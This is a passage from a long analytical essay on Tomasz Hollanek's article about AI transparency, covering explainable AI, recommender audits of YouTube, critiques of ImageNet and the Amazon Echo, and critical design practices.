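# Tomasz Hollanek's "AI transparency: a matter of reconciling design with critique"

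## The article and the calls for transparent AI that it answers

Tomasz Hollanek's article "AI transparency: a matter of reconciling design with critique" is about what it would take to make artificial intelligence understandable to the people it affects. Hollanek argues that engineers cannot achieve this alone, because all design works by hiding things from users. In his view, useful transparency has to come from critique, which means examining objects for the power relations they embody, and designers have to make critique part of their work.

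Hollanek works on design theory, technology ethics and critical studies of AI. The University of Cambridge lists him as a postdoctoral research fellow at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He submitted the article to the journal *AI & Society* in March 2020, and it appeared online on 17 November 2020. The journal didn't print it until October 2023, so authors often cite it as a 2023 paper. The later date is misleading because Hollanek wrote the article more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its examples are recommendation feeds, a smart speaker and image datasets.

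### Black boxes, transparency and explainable AI

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings they cannot see or follow. For example, someone who applies for a loan online knows what they entered and what answer they got, but nothing about the model that produced it. Opacity is the name for this condition, whether it comes from a company's secrecy, the observer's lack of expertise or the nature of the system.

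Transparency means making a system understandable to someone, so what its makers must show depends on the audience. Explainable AI is a narrower term for technical research on making AI models' outputs or workings understandable to people, for instance by marking the part of a photograph that most influenced a classifier's answer. In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson and colleagues (2022) regard the common approaches to explainability as too narrow for policy and propose ways to complement them.

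### The demands of 2019

By the late 2010s several international expert groups had called for opening the black box. Hollanek cites two documents of 2019 in particular.

One call for transparent AI came in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had convened. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Transparency is one of the seven requirements in the guidelines. The group wanted the data, the system and the business model to be transparent, and noted that mechanisms for tracing decisions can help with this. It also held that explanations should suit the person who receives them, and that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do.

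The mention of business models is awkward for Hollanek's case, because a group that wants to know how a company makes money from a system is already asking about more than engineering. Hollanek notes the point in a footnote but does not pursue it.

The other document is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations that experts wrote under the auspices of IEEE, the engineers' professional association. Its principle of transparency is that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable". The experts add that the level of transparency will necessarily differ for each stakeholder. A separate working group drafted an IEEE technical standard, based on the same principle, that sets out measurable, testable levels of transparency.

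The EU's AI Act has since made some of this law. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), from 2 August 2026 providers must design AI systems to inform users that they are interacting with an AI and must add machine-readable marks to generated content, while deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain other uses. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

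### Levels of opacity

Hollanek finds opacity at several levels, beginning with marketing. Some of what companies sell as an "AI solution" is simple data analysis done by human analysts, sometimes in another part of the world. The customer believes that a machine has replaced human judgement, but the seller has only hidden the people doing the work. Hollanek relies here on the writer and game designer Ian Bogost, who in 2015 criticised the metaphor of mechanical automation as misleading. Hollanek names no company, so the charge against "many companies" remains an assertion.

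Other companies use machine learning without drawing attention to it. Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is one of Hollanek's main sources, argues that firms such as Google and Facebook deliberately make their influence on people's decisions unknowable because secrecy protects their business. Facebook's News Feed, for example, can look like a plain list of what friends have posted, but an algorithm picks some hundreds of stories a day from a much larger pool.

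Opacity of this kind has a fairly simple remedy, at least in principle. Hollanek proposes labels in the interface, like the labels that tell shoppers what a product contains. Facebook or YouTube would announce that an algorithm has curated what the user sees. (The AI Act duties that the Commission lists come close to this, but they cover contact with AI systems and generated content, and a notice on ranked feeds is not among them.)

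To show that such labels would tell people something new, Hollanek cites a finding that only 24% of US college students realise that Facebook automatically prioritises certain posts and hides others. Elia Powers, who taught journalism at Towson University in Maryland, reports the survey behind this figure in *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization* (2017). Powers asked students whether the News Feed always shows every news item from the people and organisations they follow. Of the 147 who answered, 24% knew that it does not, 37% believed that it does and 39% were unsure. Powers kept the words "algorithm" and "personalization" out of the questions to avoid priming the students.

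Hollanek reports the percentage correctly but infers a lot from it. Even in a random sample of 147 people, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The question was also about whether the feed is complete, and a student could know that it leaves out posts without knowing that a program ranks them. In the same survey, 61% knew that their own clicks, likes and follows affect which news Facebook selects, so more than a third of the students understood something about personalisation but did not know that the feed leaves items out.

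Far fewer students, 30%, knew that Facebook's engineers, editors or curators influence the selection. That result would have supported Hollanek's argument better than the 24% figure, since the article is mostly about hidden human decisions.

In *Assessing and Fostering Algorithm Awareness*, Brodsky, Zomberg and colleagues asked a similar question and got a higher figure. About half of the 222 college students they studied, all Facebook users, recognised that the site does not show all their friends' posts. The two results are hard to compare directly because the wording and samples differ, and Powers collected answers before the 2016 US election, but they suggest treating the 24% as one early measurement. The case for labels holds with either figure, because even half of users not knowing is a lot.

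Labelling an AI system helps only if someone knows what to put on the label. Hollanek considers the level of machine learning itself the most important, and draws here on the sociologist Jenna Burrell. In 2016 Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. Hollanek takes up the first and third.

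The mismatch arises because a learning algorithm adjusts a very large number of numerical values until its outputs fit the training examples, and none of those values has to correspond to a human concept. An engineer with full access to the code and the values may still be unable to tell why the system gave a particular answer. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, mentions an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies on its test pictures, but might be doing so by checking for snow in the background. The classifier would have learned such a rule from its training pictures, so its developers might not know about it and could fail to disclose it without concealing anything.

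### A network built for inspection

Computer scientists had been working on this last kind of opacity for some time, and Hollanek uses one of their systems, the Transparency by Design Network, as an example. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues built it, mainly at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and described it in *Transparency by Design* (2018). It answers questions about pictures in steps that a person can watch. The pictures came from CLEVR, a test set of computer-drawn scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders of various colours, sizes and materials.

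Suppose the question asks for the colour of the cube to the right of the large metal sphere. The network proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A language component translates the question into a sequence of operations. Each operation has its own small neural network, called a module.
2. Attention modules search for large things, then metal things, then spheres. Each one produces a mask, a heat map over the picture that is bright wherever the module has found a match, and hands it to the next. The bright area shrinks until it covers only the large metal sphere.
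3. A Relate module takes this mask and moves the bright area to everything on the sphere's right.
4. Another Attention module narrows that area to the cube.
5. A Query module extracts the colour from the bright area, and a classifier turns the result into an answer.

In some earlier designs the network could learn to ignore its own attention. Mascharka and colleagues prevented this by having the modules that locate objects pass each other only masks, so a module depends on the previous mask to select which part of the picture to process. An observer can lay the masks over the picture to follow the search and see where it goes wrong.

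The network answered 99.1% of the CLEVR test questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for humans. The masks helped the team reach this accuracy. A first version scored 98.7%, but its masks showed faint attention on the empty background and did not separate nearby objects well. In one case the network mistook a cylinder for a sphere. The team penalised stray attention, which by itself lowered accuracy to 98.5%, and then doubled the resolution of the image features in each direction, which raised it to 99.1%. The masks also became much cleaner. The precision with which the highlighted regions were centred on the right objects rose from 0.41 to 0.98.

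Mascharka and colleagues also tested the network on unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour by training it on scenes in which cubes had one set of colours and cylinders another, then swapping the colours. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%, and the masks showed why. When the network had to find cubes, it missed a cyan one because its training scenes had contained no cubes in that colour. Further training on a small number of the new scenes raised accuracy on them to 96.3%.

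This gives developers real transparency, but it has limits. The Query module, which extracts the colour, produces no mask. The team did not see this as a problem, since a notion like "what shape" does not correspond to any part of the picture that a mask could highlight. The masks from other modules show which parts of the picture the network attended to, but the calculation inside each module is still as hard to read as before.

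Hollanek describes the network as a system that performs a sort of unboxing on itself, and says it reflects the most common understanding of transparency in AI research at the time. In Hollanek's view, it leaves out everything around the calculation. According to a footnote in the paper by Mascharka and colleagues, the US Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering supported the work under an Air Force contract. Hollanek does not mention this support, but it is an example of what the network's masks could not show.

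### Transparent to whom

The masks suit a developer who wants to find faults, but other people need other kinds of transparency. Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, lists eight types according to purpose and audience, and Hollanek uses two of them. A user wants enough sense of what the system is doing, and why, to predict its behaviour and decide how far to trust it. An expert or a regulator wants to audit a single decision in detail, for example after an autonomous car has crashed, and may need stored data and a record of each logical step. An explanation that satisfies the user could be useless to the regulator, while a full audit trail would contain too much detail for the user to follow.

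Hollanek makes less use of Weller's distinction between the audience of an explanation and its beneficiary. In two of the eight types, the user receives the explanation but the company benefits, because it keeps the user comfortable with the product or steers them towards a purchase. A company could reassure its users with explanations that contain no information. Weller illustrates this danger with a 1978 experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library copying machine. Their requests succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a hurry, and 93% when they gave the empty reason that they had to make copies.

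In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of early adopters who build systems out of several language-model agents, participants' ideas of transparency still divide by audience into those for developers, users and governance. One participant wanted transparency to begin at the start of development, with an account of the system's social impact, fairness and accessibility, which is closer to Hollanek's aim than either a mask or an audit trail.

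Hollanek accepts that "transparency" means different things to different groups, but argues that everyone who calls for it assumes it is a matter of design, something the makers of a system can build in if they try. Hollanek disputes this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Vilém Flusser, who regarded design as a form of trickery.

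## Why Hollanek says that design conceals

Hollanek's case that design conceals takes up the first half of the article. He does not number its steps, but they amount to four premises:

1. Making things is a form of trickery, since a finished object hides the materials and work behind it.
2. Every object is an obstacle that people use to remove other obstacles. It stores the solution to an old problem, and people then forget the problem.
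3. New design rests on layers of old design, so designers inherit decisions without noticing them.
4. AI extends this process to mental work, and large platforms profit from keeping it out of sight.

Hollanek concludes that all design is "blackboxing", his word for hiding materials, labour and earlier decisions behind a usable surface. If so, transparency by design would go against how design works.

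An imaginary video site illustrates the premises. Its home page offers each viewer twelve clips under the heading "Recommended for you", and a program called a recommender picks them.

### Making as trickery

Hollanek takes the idea of trickery from *The Shape of Things*, a collection of essays by Flusser. In the opening essay, *About the Word Design* (1993), Flusser points out that the English noun "design" can mean a plot as well as a plan. He connects "machine" with a Greek word for a trap, and "art" with the Latin *artifex*, a craftsman who is also a trickster. He argues that people use a lever to cheat gravity, and that all culture is a trick they play on nature to escape its limits, though in the end they deceive themselves as well.

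Hollanek links design to hiding through another of Flusser's examples, the carpet. As Hanke explains in *Vilém Flusser's Philosophy of Design*, the weaver follows a design that covers the material. Someone who steps on the finished carpet sees an even surface, and Hollanek thinks the same holds for any designed object. On the video site, the surface is a grid of twelve pictures. It hides a ranking program, a record of what the viewer has watched, and the people who decided what the program should look for.

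Etymology cannot prove that design conceals, because a word's history is evidence of what earlier speakers associated with it, and today's designers may be doing something quite different. The word also has less sinister histories. Santaella, in *Astúcias do design*, starts from a dictionary that derives the English verb from the Latin *designare*, to mark out, plan, choose or point to. Flusser himself ends by admitting that he set out to expose the word's deceptive side, and that stressing its relation to "sign" would have led him to a different but "equally plausible" explanation. Hollanek does not mention this. *Im Spielraum der Ironie. Wie Vilém Flusser über Design schrieb*, an article on how Flusser wrote about design, describes his style as essayistic and ironic, which is another reason not to treat the word histories as evidence.

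The examples also blur the difference between hiding something and deceiving someone. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, which is rarely necessary to make a thing easy to use. A lever "cheats" gravity, but it works in full view and doesn't mislead anyone who uses it. A carpet does hide its threads, but its owner knows they are there. If the video site leaves its ranking formula off the page, it is hiding something. If the program mainly chose clips that keep people watching adverts, the site would be deceiving them, because they would take "Recommended for you" as advice about what suits them.

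The rest of the argument depends only on the weaker claim that finished objects hide how they came about. Flusser's example of the plastic pen, which Hollanek leaves out, supports this claim better than the lever does. Companies give such pens away as advertising. Great ideas from art and science went into their design, but people don't notice the design and value those ideas as little as they value the material and the work.

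### Objects as obstacles

In September 1988 Flusser spoke about everyday objects at a design congress in Ulm. Hanke identifies the talk as Flusser's first article on design. Its theme, which Hollanek adopts, is that an object is an obstacle people use to remove obstacles. The Latin *objectum* and the Greek *problema* both originally meant something thrown in the way.

In Hollanek's account of progress, somebody solves a problem by making an object. Others use the object as a template for more complex things, which become templates in turn, and each new layer covers the one before.

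No viewer could browse millions of clips, and the video site's engineers had to remove that obstacle. To do so, they had to tell the program what counts as a good recommendation. Suppose they chose the number of minutes watched because it is easy to count. Five years later, a new team inherits this measure along with the code and treats it as a fact about quality. The old solution is now an obstacle for someone who has made a clear two-minute film about mending a tap, because rambling twenty-minute films score higher and the short one reaches hardly anyone.

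Something like this could easily happen, but a stored solution doesn't force people to forget the problem. The first team could have recorded why it chose minutes watched and what it feared might go wrong.

Flusser also thought that designers could influence how much their objects obstruct other people. In Hanke's account, he saw objects of use as mediating between the people who make them and the people who come later. He thought that the more a designer attends to the object alone, the more it will obstruct those later people. Flusser called this designing irresponsibly, and complained that a culture preoccupied with technical progress regards responsible design as a step backwards. Hollanek keeps the idea that designed objects are obstacles but drops this difference of degree. That is a loss, because if some designs obstruct less than others, designers can aim for less obstruction without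 ceasing to design.

### Layers of old decisions

Hollanek draws on the theorist Benjamin Bratton to move from single objects to whole infrastructures. In 2015 Bratton named the worldwide accumulation of hardware and software "the Stack", calling it "an accidental megastructure" that people build both deliberately and unwittingly. His essay *The Black Stack*, published in e-flux, lists six layers: Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User. Bogost explains in a review for Critical Inquiry that the Earth layer covers the materials and energy that computing demands.

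The person watching clips sees only the interface but depends on everything beneath it, including TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. A review of Bratton's book in Public Seminar (2016) describes how computers following these rules send information in packets across a "dumb" network, with the complex processing done by the devices at its edges. This allowed the internet to grow in ways nobody had planned. The review also names rivals to today's layers that failed or were cut short, among them the Soviet internet and Cybersyn, the cybernetician Stafford Beer's project for managing Chile's economy.

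Hollanek takes from a later book by Bratton the claim that a decision which looks independent always depends on earlier ones, made by "remote ancestral agents". It is hard to deny that new design builds on old, but how much this conceals varies greatly from layer to layer. TCP/IP is a published standard, and since it carries every clip in the same way, it has almost no influence on which clips the site recommends. The choice of minutes watched has a large influence, and the company may never have published it. Someone investigating the recommender would need to tell these two kinds of layer apart, and Hollanek's picture of layers upon layers gives no way to do so.

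### Automated judgement and who profits from it

AI systems take over cognitive tasks, such as judging what is relevant to a person. Hollanek connects this with what Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, an economic order in which companies treat human experience as free raw material. According to *Surveil and Predict*, a review of Zuboff's theory in La Vie des idées, digital technology turns what people do into behavioural data. Zuboff calls these data a "behavioral surplus" because companies use them for more than improving their service. Algorithms use this surplus to predict, for instance, how likely someone is to click on an advert, and companies sell these predictions.

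Hollanek adds that the patterns in the data also shape new products, which then guide people's behaviour without their knowing. The video site would record which clips a viewer opens and when they give up on one. This record helps the company improve the next twelve suggestions and sell advertisers access to people likely to click. Viewers benefit because they find clips with little effort. But the company earns more the longer they stay, and some might leave if they understood this better, so it has a motive to say little about how the recommender works.

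Hollanek then asks whether this is specific to surveillance capitalism. He answers that the reliance on past decisions is far older, and that the need for transparency concerns "the very essence of our culture" more than company secrecy or algorithms. This weakens the argument. A company's interest in secrecy is a particular cause that a disclosure law might address. If the cause is culture itself, then a public library that recommends books and sells no adverts has the same problem as the video site, and Zuboff's analysis of profit no longer explains much.

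### Pencils, doors and neural networks

Flusser's examples of design include pencils, doors and tents. If these are black boxes too, it is unclear why anyone should worry about AI in particular. Hollanek answers mainly by pointing to scale. People find it harder to distinguish the tool from the material as layers accumulate and machines take over mental work.

Flusser's writing on photography offers a better answer. In *Flusser on Artificial Intelligence*, Tratnik acknowledges that Flusser never addressed AI explicitly, but shows that he described the camera as a black box and the photographer as its "functionary", someone who selects from possibilities already contained in the camera's program. Tratnik sees users of AI in the same position, choosing among a system's outputs while believing themselves autonomous. Unlike a pencil, the video site narrows its users' options in this way, since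 viewers choose freely, but only among twelve clips that the program has picked.

Another difference is the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning, an idea Hollanek himself takes from Burrell. A joiner explaining a door faces no such mismatch. Yet Hollanek subordinates it to the general habit of blackboxing. Because his theory puts doors and neural networks in one category, it barely addresses the mismatch that led computer scientists to work on explanations.

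### How much follows

Hollanek writes that "design has always been a form of blackboxing". Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that design must always conceal, and he can hardly think it must, since he asks designers to change. A bicycle, for example, is a partial exception. Its chain, gears and brakes are in plain view, and a rider can work out what each part does. But the rider can't learn from the bicycle who mined the metal or what the factory paid its workers. Hollanek's premises are much more convincing about this hidden history than about how objects work. They support the conclusion that an object's origins, and whose interests it serves, will stay hidden unless somebody works to reveal them.

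Hollanek makes a stronger claim in the abstract, that "only" the transparency that arises from critique can help produce systems that are less deceptive and more just. Taken literally, this conflicts with the body of the article, where he grants that particular problems, such as algorithmic bias, can have targeted solutions in policy, engineering standards or education. If a new standard makes a recommender less biased, then something other than critique has helped make it more just.

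Hollanek's distinction between the particular and the total suggests a way to reconcile them. Suppose a test finds that the video site shows girls fewer clips about engineering careers, and a regulator orders the company to correct this. Neither the test nor the order addresses whether a site should try to maximise minutes watched. Perhaps only critique can examine such assumptions. That claim is defensible, though narrower than the one in the abstract. A defender could also reply that someone had to object to bias before any standard dealt with it, so critique lies behind the standard too. But that reply justifies the word "only" by counting almost any objection as critique, including those that engineers raise about their own work.

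### Two rival proposals

Two groups published their own accounts of transparency in the four weeks before Hollanek's article appeared online. He had submitted the article months earlier and discusses neither account. In both, transparency remains a matter of design, so they are a good test of his claim that design cannot be enough.

Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, propose nine principles, addressed mainly to engineers. They link the name to earlier work that includes the question-answering network by Mascharka and colleagues, but their model is privacy by design, which EU data protection law has adopted. The principles fall into three phases:

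- During design, developers plan for transparency from the outset, treat it as more than a release of information, and suit what they communicate to the audience.
- Once the system is in use, they explain what data it processes and how, which criteria it decides by and why these are justifiable, and what risks it carries.
- The organisation lets outsiders audit the system, responds to questions and concerns, and reports regularly on how the system is doing.

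Felzmann and colleagues' proposal for transparency by design is very different from a network that displays its own attention. They stress that a system can be open while its creators escape accountability because of their power. Their main example is the removal of posts on social media. Platforms publish transparency reports that critics regard as mostly performative, while individual users often don't learn how the platform reached a decision. The platforms also outsource much of the work to people in countries such as the Philippines and India, who often find it traumatic. Hollanek wants to expose this kind of hidden labour, which the proposal already takes into account. Felzmann and colleagues even accept that some uses of an untraceable system may be unjustifiable.

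Hollanek's argument does apply to the principles' reliance on organisations being willing to follow them. Felzmann and colleagues call their framework a tool for reflection and hope that it might one day develop into law, as privacy by design did. Even if it became law, the video site could follow all nine principles and still maximise minutes watched.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, start from a complaint similar to Hollanek's. From one common kind of explanation, a rejected loan applicant learns what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income, but not why the lender judges people by income at all. Such an explanation can also fail to reveal discrimination, for example when a postcode stands in for race.

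Their alternative, design publicity, means publishing what the public needs in order to judge whether a system's decisions are justified. They illustrate it with a football stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the gates to keep out terrorists. The vendor and the owners would have to disclose the following:

1. The goals, and whom they benefit. Here the system should prevent attacks, and also be reliable, fair and not too disruptive.
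2. How the vendor translated the goals into quantities. It might count admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and define fairness as equal error rates across the legally defined race and gender groups.
3. How well the system performs, how the vendor tested it, and under what conditions it does worse, such as poor lighting.
4. Proof that the system applies the same rules to everyone, with an announcement whenever retraining changes it.

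Each disclosure gives people something to dispute without having to follow the calculations inside the model. Security experts might reply that missing a terrorist is far worse than stopping a fan, and campaigners might find racial bias in the database of suspects' faces. Loi and colleagues welcome such disputes because they expect any justification to be imperfect and want the public to be able to revise it.

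Design publicity would make public the video site's choice of minutes watched and the reasons for it. That meets much of Hollanek's demand to know whose interests a system serves, so his case against transparency by design is weaker here than against the network. But part of his case still holds, because Loi and colleagues accept profit as a goal that can justify a system in a market society, whereas Zuboff objects to this way of making a profit.

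A company can also disclose only the choices it knows it has made. The stadium's vendor compares error rates across the legally defined race and gender groups. People who fit none of those groups are missing from the comparison, and a vendor that takes the categories for granted would see no reason to mention their absence.

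## Critique and critical design as the remedy

Hollanek proposes critique as the remedy for concealment. He uses the term for a broad set of methods that metaphorically take objects apart to reveal how their hidden layers reflect social and economic structures, and how the power relations in those structures cause injustice and exploitation. He calls this process "unboxing", the reverse of blackboxing. Its aim is to help people resist or change systems of power, which he thinks they must first be able to see.

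The methods come from Critical Theory. Max Horkheimer and other thinkers influenced by Marx began this tradition in Frankfurt in the 1930s, aiming to free people from domination as well as to explain society. Hollanek also includes later fields such as critical race theory, queer theory and decolonial theory. A critic using these methods would ask who gains and who loses when the imaginary video site's recommender maximises minutes watched, and why the measure seems normal to everyone at the company.

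### Insides without an explanation

Hollanek thinks that opening an object isn't enough, and he illustrates this with two sets of pictures. The first set comes from the *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot and Jean le Rond d'Alembert edited in eighteenth-century France. Its illustrated entries on crafts include one on artificial flowers, which begins with a workshop where a dozen people do different jobs. Further plates show the templates for shaping the petals, and the last shows the finished product, so a reader can follow how cloth becomes a flower.

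The artist Todd McLellan takes devices apart and photographs the pieces. Every part is visible, but Hollanek points out that someone who dismantles a smartphone still won't learn how it works or, more importantly, in whose interest. This is apparent transparency, because the viewer sees the parts but understands no more than before.

Hollanek tests both whether an object shows how something works and whether it shows who benefits, and an object can pass one test and fail the other. The flower plates in the *Encyclopédie* explain how the work proceeds, but a picture of people at their benches can't show what they earned or who kept the profit. The question-answering network that Mascharka and colleagues built has the same weakness, since its masks don't show whom the system serves. If the second test matters most, the *Encyclopédie* is a poor model for critique.

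### What YouTube recommends

Hollanek's first example of critique applied to AI is AlgoTransparency, a project led by Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who had worked on recommendations at YouTube. According to the project's description, its program uses an account with no viewing history to search YouTube for a term such as an election candidate's name, then clicks on the first recommended video six times in a row. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

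Chaslot published his first well-known result after the 2016 US election. He found that more than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether the search was for "Trump" or "Clinton" (The Markup, 2022). In later searches, phrases such as "vaccines facts" and "global warming" led towards conspiracy theories and anti-science videos (MIT Technology Review, 2018). YouTube replied that its system had changed substantially since Chaslot worked there, and that it now considered viewers' satisfaction as well as watch time.

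Hollanek concludes that YouTube's recommendations exploit controversy and, contrary to the company's claims, have nothing to do with the individual user's interests. The experiment can't show this, because an account with no history gives YouTube no interests to base recommendations on. It shows only what YouTube recommends to a new user. The 80% figure also needs a comparison, because if most election videos on YouTube favoured Trump, even a random selection would have favoured him too.

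Chaslot later helped measure how the recommendations changed. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected recommendations every day for 15 months, starting from the newest videos on more than 1,000 news and information channels. A classifier used each video's title, transcript and comments to estimate how likely it was to promote a conspiracy theory. Such videos made up almost 10% of recommendations at their peak in late 2018. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer of them, and by June the share had briefly fallen to 3% before rising again. Weighted by the popularity of the videos that led to them, conspiracy recommendations were only 40% less common in early 2020 than when YouTube made the announcement.

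None of this shows how the recommender affects what people watch. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using groups of four bots. All four first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched what the person had actually watched next, while the other three chose among YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit this conclusion to the period after YouTube's 2019 changes, so it doesn't refute Chaslot's earlier findings.

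Other results are mixed. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 automated accounts and found no meaningful rise in ideological extremity as the accounts followed recommendations. But a growing share of the videos came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested nearly 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. More slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable short-term effect on their political attitudes.

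The closest recent counterpart to Chaslot's work partly supports him. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent bots with no viewing history to YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Far-left politicians' videos appeared about 444,000 times among the recommendations and far-right politicians' videos about 151,000 times. Videos from politicians of the centre, moderate left and moderate right together appeared fewer than 1,500 times. The imbalance was there from the first step, before the bots had watched much. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their design whether YouTube created the imbalance or the extremes supplied more videos.

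There is fairly good evidence that YouTube's default selection can be very lopsided, but much weaker evidence, at least since 2019, that it draws people towards extremes. Hollanek's sentence about exploiting controversy does not distinguish between these two claims.

### Audit or critique?

The AlgoTransparency experiment doesn't require a theory of power. Someone who had never heard of Horkheimer, or who rejected the idea of surveillance capitalism, could run the code and count the videos. Hollanek says the experiment should turn our attention from how YouTube operates to "why it works at all", but clicking on recommendations produces no evidence about why, and he takes his answer from Zuboff.

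A defender could reply that somebody has to decide what to count. Chaslot looked for divisive and false videos because he worried about their effect on the public. He also objected that YouTube keeps important figures to itself, which is a complaint about power as much as about data. Outsiders can't tell whether a video with 2.5 million views was recommended 50 million times, or only 500,000 times and shared a lot between friends.

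Still, ordinary public concern is enough to motivate a project like AlgoTransparency, and Chaslot's own solutions are an engineer's, such as the prototype he built in 2011 to gradually broaden a user's search results. AlgoTransparency is best understood as an audit that critics can use. Hollanek's leading example therefore achieved much of the transparency we need by counting, which weighs against his claim that "only" critique can yield it.

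### Tracing labour and labels

The other two main examples are much closer to critique as Hollanek defines it. In *Anatomy of an AI System*, Crawford and Joler (2018) drew a large map of everything involved in making, running and discarding an Amazon Echo smart speaker. They built the map from triangles adapted from Marx. In each triangle, workers use tools to turn a resource into a product, which becomes the resource for the next triangle. Ore is turned into metal, metal into components, and components into the speaker, which ends up as waste.

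The map shows what no one could learn by opening an Echo, including lithium extraction in Bolivia, hazardous factory work and the people who label training data. Crawford and Joler also show the owner as both a customer and an unpaid worker, because each command and rephrased question helps Amazon improve the system.

They also compare incomes: cobalt miners earned about a dollar a day, while Amazon's then chief executive, Jeff Bezos, made an average of $275 million a day in early 2018. The comparison is striking but uneven, because the miners' figure is a wage and Bezos's comes from an index of billionaires' wealth, which moves with share prices. Much of the map would also apply to an ordinary radio. The parts specific to AI are the labelled data, the recorded voices and the user's unpaid training work.

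In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen examined ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures that researchers had gathered from the internet to train image recognition. Online pieceworkers sorted the pictures into over 20,000 categories taken from WordNet, an older database of English words. Nobody seems to have asked whether a photograph can show what each noun for a person describes. The 2,833 categories for people included "Bad Person", "Failure" and "Loser", as well as racist slurs. One picture of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labeled "snob".

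To let people experience this, Crawford and Paglen trained a model on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph and got it back with a label.

This critique led the ImageNet team to decide to remove half of the dataset's 1.5 million images of people. Crawford and Paglen, quoted in The Art Newspaper (2019), welcomed the decision but doubted how far such "technical de-biasing" could go. The team rejected a much larger share of its own categories, concluding in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) that at most 158 of 2,832 should stay.

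According to the same paper, most researchers used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which described people (bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver). Crawford and Paglen had to train a special model to get the insults in ImageNet Roulette. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the makers of a famous dataset were willing to overlook, but much weaker evidence of how image recognition systems in use treated people.

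Critics can also repeat the fault they expose. Crawford and Paglen object that ImageNet's creators took people's pictures without their knowledge. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, replies that Crawford and Paglen themselves exhibited faces from research datasets without authorisation. He adds that they treat very different datasets as if they were the same. Some contain photographs of laboratory volunteers who consented on precisely known terms, while others contain pictures copied in bulk from the internet, for which consent is uncertain or unknown. Lyons has a stake in this, as he helped create one of the laboratory datasets that Crawford and Paglen criticise, but the distinction is real. A critic looking for one underlying structure can easily miss such differences.

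### Is "black box" the wrong idea?

Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, make a more general objection. They think that scholars in the humanities, their own field, have borrowed the idea of the black box from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication, without checking whether it fits AI. A scholar who assumes that AI is a black box will study only its inputs and outputs. The result is often a folk theory, which seems to explain what the system does but has no connection to how it works.

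They also object to judging a system by one striking output. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, and critics built arguments on this flaw until newer models no longer had it. They argue that systems whose outputs vary by chance need a critique that takes chance into account.

The second charge mostly doesn't apply to AlgoTransparency, because the project repeats its searches and averages the results. The first charge applies more. Hollanek praises the project for trying to "unbox" YouTube's logic from its effects alone, but draws a conclusion about personalisation that those effects can't support. He never explains how a recommender learns or what it maximises, so his readers can't notice the problem.

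In Hollanek's defence, his claim about the black box mainly concerns forgotten history and hidden labour. Offert and Dhaliwal similarly stress that new AI models reuse the designs, and often whole parts, of earlier ones, much as Hollanek says that new design rests on old. Crawford and Paglen also examined ImageNet directly, reading its categories and looking at its pictures. Offert and Dhaliwal want more of this close reading and more openness to the technical disciplines. They object to critics who skip the technical detail, and Hollanek could accept that objection without giving up his main thesis.

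### Three ways to design critically

Critique of finished products comes too late to change how people make them. Hollanek therefore wants designers to work critically themselves and suggests they learn from three existing practices.

Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who pioneered critical design in the late 1990s, describe it as "critical thought translated to materiality". They make objects that lead people to question everyday life and imagine how it could be different. For their 2001 Placebo Project, they built household objects and placed them with volunteers to explore how people feel about the electromagnetic fields around electrical devices. One was a table with compasses set into its top, whose needles twitched when someone put a phone or laptop on it. The table made its owner aware of the fields but gave no protection from them, leaving the owner to decide whether to care.

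In Matt Ratto's critical making, which he described in 2011, people build something together to think about a social and technical issue. The building and the conversation around it matter more than the finished object. In one of Ratto's workshops, participants assembled small electronic "flowers" that exchanged signals, as a way of discussing "walled gardens", online services that keep their users and data inside their own boundaries.

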